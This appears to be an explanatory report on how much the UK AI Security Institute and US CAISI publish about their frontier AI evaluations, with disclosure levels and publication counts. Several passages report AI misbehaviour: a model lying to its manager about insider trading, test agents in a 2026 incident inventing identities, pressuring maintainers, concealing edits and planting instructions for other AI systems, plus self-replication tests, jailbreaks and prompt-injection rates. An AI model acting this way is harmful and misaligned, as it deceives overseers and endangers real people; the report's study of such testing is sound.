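# Public Transparency of Government Frontier AI Evaluations under National-Security Mandates

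## What is a government AI evaluation, and what can be published about one?

A government AI evaluation is a test of an AI model that a state body runs or commissions to learn what the model can do, how well its protections hold and how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, do this work for their governments. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and often test them before their developers release them. The public later uses many of these models but sees only part of what the testers found.

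People disagree about how much more the public should see. Those who favour secrecy argue that some findings would help an attacker, and that developers share trade secrets only in confidence. Those who favour openness answer that outsiders cannot check a secret test or hold a government to account for how it used the result. The dispute intensified in June 2026, when the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), drew a contrast with car testing, in which the US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public.

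### Two institutes that depend on consent

The UK government launched UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that a public body was needed because developers' own safety tests followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. It also argued that only a government could test for national-security risks, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and committed to making the institute's work available to the world. The institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for a decision to release one.

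The American counterpart grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST announced the institute's first agreements with developers in August 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News.

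Neither institute can demand a model or block a release. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI until after release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The same month, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) concluded that the institute can no longer take it for granted. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also found goodwill too weak a basis. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety, including the lack of a legal right to model access and of any power to halt deployment. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds,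 has since rejected a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain acting alone could lose access to technology that other countries develop, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Dependence on consent probably also affects what an institute publishes. If it needs access to a company's next model, it has some reason to hesitate before releasing information the company would rather keep private.

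### From access to publication

An evaluation starts with an access agreement, whose terms determine how much the testers can learn. Publicly released models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester with only the public version would be measuring refusals. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute therefore asked for a "helpful only" version, which answers without the usual refusals, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on chosen material. Developers often agree. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from the filters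 that screen conversations. This access improves the tests, but it also leaves governments holding material that no company would want published.

The testers next need something to test. UK AISI begins with a risk model, a worked-out path from an ability to a harm, such as from skill at coding to an attack on critical infrastructure. It then picks among several kinds of test:

- Automated question sets, which a second AI model marks against a scheme written by experts.
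- Agent tasks, in which the model gets software tools and works through many steps on its own. A common form is "capture the flag", where the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system.
- Red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand.
- Human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as web search.

The institute's plan was to run the less intensive tests first and follow up with more intensive ones if a result was worrying. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A fuller round with some expert probing takes one to two weeks, and the most intensive work takes several weeks. Because the model may be close to release, staff write and approve the method and a draft of the report before they receive the model.

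The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out everything the model can do. Testers adjust prompts and settings, give the model tools, train it further or break through its safeguards. If they try less hard than a determined attacker would, the result makes the model look safer than it is. They can also overstate the model's abilities by tuning their prompts on the same tasks that later produce the score, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. UK AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out a model's full abilities, so a published score is better read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

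Human experts or software then mark the results. A captured flag is easy to score, while an open-ended answer needs a careful marking scheme. Partial credit shows how close a model came to completing a task it failed. Testers also need a baseline from people or earlier models doing the same tasks, because a percentage means little by itself.

The findings go first to the developer, ideally with time to act on them. Anthropic credits government testers with finding weaknesses that it patched, and one attack that led it to restructure its safeguards. Testing after release can still find problems, but eWeek points out that it is then too late to change the safeguards before launch. Findings also reach other parts of government. In the US, experts from several agencies may join the tests, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

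The question of publication arises only after the company and the security agencies have the results. The remaining decision is whether to share them with the public, which includes outside scientists, the model's users and most legislators. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) said early on that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It can publish quickly. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

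### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Evaluations measure three different properties, though people often group them together as "safety testing." The AI Safety Institute gave an early example of each.

The institute's researchers tested capability with 101 microbiology questions and found that the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. To test safeguards, the institute worked with the company Faculty AI to see how easily a user could get past a model's refusals. Basic prompting succeeded at once, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. The example of behaviour came from Apollo Research, a British testing organisation. Apollo placed a model in a simulated trading firm, told it that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its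 manager about doing so.

Test results for a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour cannot substitute for one another. A model with dangerous biology capabilities may be acceptable on the market if its safeguards hold, but much less so if a novice can remove them in an afternoon. Behaviour matters too, because a model can cause harm even when no user intends it. When a government announces that it has "tested" a model, readers therefore need to know what it tested for.

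### New names and narrower mandates

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

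Kyle insisted that the work would not change. Ten days later, in a statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he described the security priorities as the ones the team had "always" had. That is only partly right, because the founding list of things to test also included biased outputs and discrimination. A year before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute had published a bias test in which a model gave careers advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less so. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the narrower approach risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security"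 could clear systems before they were ready. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute's remit still covered risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

The American change followed on 3 June 2025, with a different argument. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would be free of such limits. Yet the duties of the new centre, CAISI, were still largely about security. It was to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to assess adversaries' AI systems. In autumn 2026 CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards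 for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This happened around the time of President Trump's order of 29 September that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Dickey describes in *AI by any other name*. The duties listed on the centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of 2025.

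Neither government announced a new rule on publishing results when it made the 2025 changes, but the British wording shifted. In 2023 ministers had offered the institute's work to the world, and in February 2025 Kyle spoke of sharing its research "with our allies". Sharing research with allies does not rule out sharing it more widely, and whether the institute's practice changed has to be judged from its publication record.

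### Five levels of disclosure

A government can reveal a great deal or very little about the same test, so a five-step scale describes that record better than the labels "published" and "secret." In an invented example, an institute asks an unreleased model, Model A, to break into 20 simulated company networks.

| Level | What the institute makes public |
|---|---|
| 1. That a test took place | It tested Model A before release. |
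| 2. Scope | The test covered cyberattacks on simulated company networks, with the model's safeguards switched off. |
| 3. Headline finding | Model A can break into small, weakly defended networks without human help. |
| 4. Scores for a named model | Model A broke into 6 of the 20 networks. The best earlier model managed 2. |
| 5. Full method and data | The networks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget, marking rules and a record of every run. |

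One example of a level 1 disclosure is in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), where the institute's chair mentioned that it had tested a frontier model before deployment but didn't name the model or give any result. For models already on the market, the same report also gave a headline finding, that even basic "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round refusals) defeated their safeguards. NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations is also a level 1 disclosure.

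At level 2, a reader can see what the institute did not test, such as biological risks. At level 3, the reader also gets a conclusion but must take it on trust. At level 4, the reader can compare models, though the comparison is less reliable than it seems. Suppose Model A has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a particular network on each attempt. If the testers allow ten independent attempts instead of one, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two honest institutes could therefore publish very different scores for the same model, and only the details at level 5 would explain why.

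The scale applies to each finding separately because one report may give full scores for cyberattacks and barely mention biology. UK AISI has publicly released Inspect, the program it uses to run tests, but open software alone does not amount to level 5, because outsiders also need the tasks and prompts to repeat a particular evaluation.

### Four reasons for silence

Suppose the institute stops at level 1 and tells the public only that it tested Model A. It could have any of four different reasons for doing so, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

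The material may be classified, meaning that a government has formally restricted it because disclosure could damage national security. This could happen if the simulated networks copied a real defence system, or if the testers used intelligence about a hostile group. Much national-security testing is unclassified, however, so an unpublished result isn't necessarily a classified one. CAISI's mandate is for unclassified evaluations, although its 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments.

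Hazardous detail is information that would help someone cause harm, whatever its formal status. If Model A found a working way into software that real companies use, the record of that run would help anyone who had it attack those companies. Most such detail is at level 5. Saying only that the institute tested for cyberattacks would give a criminal very little help.

Developer confidentiality protects the company. The institute may have promised not to reveal an unreleased product or the design of its safeguards, and UK AISI even uses code names for the main developers and for each pre-release test. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledges that staff relied on non-public tools and safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI. Model A's existence no longer needs protection once the model is on sale, but the workings of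 its filters might need it for years.

The remaining limits on publication are political or administrative choices. Ministers may not want to embarrass a company or undercut their own policy, or an office may lack the staff to clear a report. CAISI has had no permanent director for months, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which led critics quoted by ABC News to worry that someone could alter or mute its findings. A choice to withhold can also have a legitimate scientific reason. UK AISI fears that developers will train their models to pass a known test, which is a good reason to withhold the questions but a weak one to withhold the scores.

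Governments seldom state which reason for withholding information applies. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The UK institute's 2024 formula, "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related", combines several reasons. An outsider can at least ask how much information a given reason justifies withholding, and for how long. For example, a dangerous detail in the record of one run doesn't justify concealing that the test took place.

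## Has the UK institute published less since it became a security institute?

By a simple count, UK AISI has not published less since its name changed on 14 February 2025. The blog index on its website lists 97 entries from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, with 25 from before the change and 72 from after it. Two of the earlier entries and seven of the later ones name a model that the institute tested. But this total counts a notice about grants the same as a test report of more than 40 pages, so the entries need to be sorted before they can show much about openness.

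### Sorting the list

The count below puts each entry in one group, based on its title and the short summary under it. An entry is a named evaluation if its title or summary names a model that the institute tested. It counts as anonymised or pooled results if it describes how AI models performed, behaved or affected people without naming any model. "Methods and research" covers new tests, software, work on safeguards and policy analysis. "Organisational news" covers partnerships, grants, progress reports and plans. Undated entries take the year of the entries next to them on the list.

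| Type of entry | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 26 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of named models | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Anonymised or pooled results | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Methods and research | 11 | 21 | 19 |
| Organisational news | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

Someone else sorting the same list would probably move several entries between the lower groups. The count in the top row is more reliable, but it is slightly too low because some posts name models only in their main text. Two examples are the institute's report on its July 2026 testing incident and its May 2026 post on the pace of cyber progress.

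Evaluations that name the tested model made up 8% of entries before the institute changed its name and about 10% after, a negligible difference with numbers this small. But no entry from 18 December 2024 to 26 November 2025 names a tested model, and the institute had its new name for nine of those eleven months. Anyone who checked in the autumn of 2025 would have had good reason to think the institute had stopped publishing named evaluations.

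### What the institute published as a safety institute

UK AISI published its first results in May 2024 without naming the models. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covered five language models already in public use, labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu pointed out in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) that outsiders did not know which products these were or whether the institute had the latest versions.

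The post was otherwise fairly detailed. The cyber test used 83 public puzzles for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 that experts wrote privately to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but struggled with the university ones. On more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as human experts. Purple and Blue finished 20–40% of the software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but none of the longer ones. The models did worst on safeguards, complying at least once in five tries with almost every harmful question under simple attacks that UK AISI devised.

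The post fits awkwardly on the five-level scale. It reported many scores but none for a named model, so it counts as level 3.

Six months later, the UK institute began naming the models it tested, in joint work with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The two institutes tested two models before release and published the results afterwards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared four weeks after the model's release, and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared 13 days after o1's release. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several earlier ones. The main scores are below, with the best earlier model in brackets.

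| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| US: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

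The o1 column has two figures for the UK cyber test because the institutes published two. In their online summary, the model scores 36%, ten points behind the best earlier model. In the full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), it scores 46%, which ties with that earlier model. An error of that size matters because it changes whether o1 is judged worse than what people can already use or just as good. Outsiders can spot the conflict only because both documents are public.

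The technical reports also make the scores easier to interpret. For example, the 45% in the US cyber test means o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, while its average on a single attempt was 35%. In the report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the tools they gave the model, the number of steps it could take, how they adjusted the prompts on practice tasks and how they calculated their error bars. They warned that the tests did not show whether the model was safe or fit for release.

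The American half relied on public question sets, so a capable outsider could repeat much of it, and it came close to level 5. The British half was at level 4 because 32 of its 47 cyber challenges were private.

In biology, however, the American institute published its results for both models, while the British institute ran tests but withheld its results. The American results showed that Sonnet scored below human experts on most types of practical research question, but with specialist software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. In both reports, the British institute stated only that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The reports came out in November and December 2024, when it was still a safety institute.

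### From names to pools, and back

On 26 November 2025, UK AISI published its first named evaluation since its renaming. It examined whether three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5) behaved as their developer intended. UK AISI listed it as insights from "alignment evaluations", the field's term for tests of whether a model behaves as people want. The listing alone puts it at level 2, since it identifies the models and the subject. The subject was also new for a named report, because the 2024 reports covered capabilities and safeguards.

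Three weeks later the institute went the other way. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and named none of them in its results. Most of its charts follow the best score so far as new models come out, so a reader can see how fast the frontier moves but not who is on it. Staff generally ran each task ten times per model. Some of the main findings were:

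- Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
- The length of cyber task that a model could finish alone was doubling about every eight months.
- On open-ended biology and chemistry questions, the best models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%.
- People with no scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they had an AI model's help as well as the internet.
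- Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

This is a lot of information, much of it about chemistry, biology and loss of control, where a security body might have chosen to publish nothing. But pooling the results hides which system each one belongs to, which readers could use. The institute compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a general way past the first system's defences against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The report calls them Model A and Model B, so a hospital or bank choosing between AI suppliers can't tell which system had the stronger defences.

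UK AISI said it withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and left out model names because it wanted to show trends, not rank companies. Only the first is a security reason. The second is an editorial choice, and it is the greater loss to readers, because naming Model A would not carry the danger of publishing a list of attempts to break into it. The report counts as level 3. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, was more generous in *Our 2025 year in review*, writing that the report gave the public and policymakers a clear picture grounded in data. The institute promised regular editions, but no second one had appeared on its list by late October 2026.

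### Named cyber scores in 2026

UK AISI's April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is the clearest case of a security institute openly publishing a security finding. It covered two kinds of test of Anthropic's model. In the easier kind, capture the flag, the model succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

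The harder test was a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the control systems of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network rather than in the control systems.

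UK AISI's ranges had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against good defences. The score was still rising when each attempt hit its limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

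OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got its own report soon afterwards, and in May the institute compared it with Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. The newer version had no new product name, so a score published under a model's name can go out of date without the name changing.

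That post also reported how long a task each model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Both models did so well that the method nearly stopped working. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though UK AISI had limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI said it kept this low limit to compare models over time, and that the limit understated what the models could do. It also acknowledged that experts had timed only some of the tasks and that the other times were estimates.

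Both evaluations reach level 4 but not level 5. Outsiders do not have the full set of tasks, but the institute has described the ranges in a separate paper. It has also named open-weight models, which anyone can download, in two 2026 posts, one of them a joint assessment with CAISI of China's Kimi K3.

### The test that reached real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team checked the records and found that an AI agent in a routine cyber test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where many programmers share code. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

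UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The testers had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

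The worst sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will use. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

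The attempts failed, and UK AISI found no harm, although it said some actions had a limited effect outside the test. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. The institute acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These figures allow only a rough comparison between the two models because the runs were not independent. Most of the activity belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left. The 21% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that Mythos 5 will do this in a new test.

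The institute accepted much of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real, and described the evidence as mixed.

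The institute also published a 35-page technical report that suggests five contributing factors, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The institute told GitHub and other affected parties, and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable, and published an update on its security changes on 1 October. Anthropic left this incident out of its study of four others in which its models got into real systems, but said it also planned to examine the British records.

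*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a further analysis published on 23 October, shifted the focus from the test's design to why Mythos 5 had pursued the supply-chain attack and what UK AISI could learn from it about model behaviour and oversight. Between August and October, UK AISI had named the models, described its own errors and then returned to the question of cause, which is unusual for any government body.

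This disclosure is somewhat weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because the institute could hardly have kept the whole incident secret. The malicious code was on a public website, a stranger had already argued with the agent about it, and GitHub had to be told. But the institute could have published only two paragraphs, and it chose to give the number of runs, the split between models and a list of its own mistakes. The disclosure is at level 4 for behaviour and includes a good deal of detail about method.

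A related test followed on 28 September. UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, the model targeted simulated maintainers of open-source projects. The published headline is at level 3, a finding about a named model.

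Socket also described a separate simulation with more favourable results for Astra, which drew 34 serious warning flags across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, another OpenAI model. Both results may be right, since a model can behave better in most settings and worse in one. OpenAI made a similar point when it revised its safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Without the government's result, the public would have had a more reassuring picture of Astra.

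### Did the security framing reduce openness?

If it had, one would expect the most security-sensitive findings to disappear first. Cyberattack is about as security-sensitive as a subject can be, and it is where the institute has published the most named scores since 2025. The pattern across subjects looks like this:

| Subject | Before the change of name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Level 4 for Sonnet and o1 | Level 4 for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and others |
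| Behaviour | Not in the 2024 test reports | Named models, from level 2 to level 4 |
| Software and AI development | Level 4 for Sonnet and o1 | Level 3, pooled |
| Safeguards | Level 3 for five unnamed models, then a named finding for Sonnet | Level 3, with systems unnamed |
| Chemistry and biology | Level 3 for five unnamed models; level 2 for Sonnet and o1 | Level 3, pooled |

The institute names the models in its cyber and behaviour results but pools its chemical and biological results. The new name can't have caused this difference, because the institute withheld its biology findings on Sonnet and o1 before the name changed. The likely reason is the danger of publishing biological detail. The record has improved in one respect, since the Trends Report contains far more about biology than the two joint reports did.

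The critics' case is stronger on safeguards. In November 2024 the institute reported publicly that testers could routinely get round the safeguards of a named product. Nothing it has listed since then gives a verdict on a named model's safeguards against misuse, although the institute has continued to break them. In December 2025 it reported that it had found a general way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the omission began before it became a security institute, because the o1 report of December 2024 already left out safeguards.

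The named reports have also become narrower. In late 2024, the report on Sonnet covered four subjects and the one on o1 covered three, which gave readers a rough profile of each model. The 2026 reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are detailed but cover only cyber. The institute can publish more while covering fewer subjects per model, and a simple count of publications could easily miss that change.

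The security framing may also have encouraged publication. The post on Mythos Preview ended with advice to organisations on updating software and controlling access, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body. Such a warning works only if the people at risk can read it. Millions of organisations have networks to defend, so publishing a cyber score has an obvious protective use. Very few people can defend against a new pathogen, and they can get a private briefing.

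### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for the rise from 23 entries to 41 is growth. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and Beaumont described a team that was still growing at the end of 2025. Developers also released more models worth testing. A larger institute with more to test would publish more even if it had become more secretive about each result, so the rise is weak evidence of greater openness. The institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's, so lack of money is an unlikely reason for not publishing, though clearing a report for release still takes staff time.

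Developer consent probably explains more. Every closed model the list names as tested comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. No Google model appears, even though the institute announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, which Beaumont says includes joint publications. The institute may have tested Google's models and found nothing worth posting, or it may have agreed not to name them. Open-weight models need nobody's permission, and they account for two of the six named evaluations in 2026. The other four are still more than in either earlier year.

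The US institute's situation may also help explain the eleven-month gap. Both named reports of 2024 were joint work with the US institute, which spent the first half of 2025 waiting for its new mandate. That mandate arrived in June. If the British institute depended on a shared process for writing and clearing such reports, it would have needed time to build its own. This is a guess, but it fits the dates at least as well as the name change does, since the gap began two months before Kyle announced the new name.

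None of this addresses the warning about superficial checks from Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which concerned the quality of the tests. An institute can publish many poor tests, but publication lets other people judge them. The Mythos Preview post makes this reasonably easy, since sceptics can read that the simulated networks had no defenders and discount the result accordingly. They have much less information about the biology tests, because the institute withholds its methods for the high-risk tasks.

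Since its remit narrowed, the institute has still published studies on subjects other than weapons and hacking, including political persuasion, flattery by chatbots and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. But it has published nothing recognisable as a successor to its 2024 test of biased careers advice, so the concern that it would neglect bias looks justified.

The institute has partly kept ministers' 2023 promise of "publicly accountable evaluations", which would seem to require that the public can tell which product did what. It now identifies the products in its results on cyberattack and some kinds of behaviour. For the rest, it offers what the Trends Report calls a shared understanding of where AI is heading, which helps ministers plan but is of little help to anyone who wants to hold a particular company to account.

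### The tests that nobody can count

All these figures describe what the institute released. Judging whether it has become more open would also require the number of tests it carried out, which it does not publish. The closest available figure is its statement that it had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025. By then its list had named five models as the subjects of evaluations: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models of November 2025. So at most about one in six tested systems had a named report, and many of those reports covered only part of what the institute examined. No comparable total exists for 2026, so the share could have risen or fallen since.

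The list also omits findings of the institute that appear in other organisations' documents. OpenAI, for instance, mentioned the government tests of o1 in its own safety report on the model. And a post can appear months after the finding it describes. The Trends Report of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber task a model could handle was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026 the institute lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. UK AISI wrote about that estimate in May, describing it as internal, and by then two new models had already done better than it predicted.

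## What has the US centre published, and what was it told to stop?

CAISI and its predecessor published seven evaluations of named models between November 2024 and July 2026. The first two covered American models and the other five covered Chinese ones. In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. By then, the centre had not published a full report on an American model for almost eighteen months.

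### Seven reports

| Published | Model | Country | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (joint with the UK) | US | 4, close to 5 |
| December 2024 | o1 (joint with the UK) | US | 4, close to 5 |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | 4 |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 4 |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | 4 |
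| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint with the UK) | China | 4 |

The table may be incomplete. NIST's official list of the centre's announcements is a poor check on it because the list omits Kimi K2 Thinking. The table leaves out technical posts such as those on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, which cover methods, including how AI agents cheat in tests.

All seven reports give scores for a named model. CAISI has published nothing like UK AISI's pooled Trends Report, so the public gets either a fairly full account of a model or almost nothing about it.

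The first report under the CAISI name compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from the report that "American AI dominates".

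The next report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, is shorter. It covers a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, and concludes that the model was China's best but still behind the leading American models. The scores are more mixed. Kimi solved 40% of one set of cyber challenges, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but it slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

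In May 2026 CAISI contradicted DeepSeek's assessment of its V4 Pro model. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model roughly level with American models about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, and some used non-public tasks.

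To combine the benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

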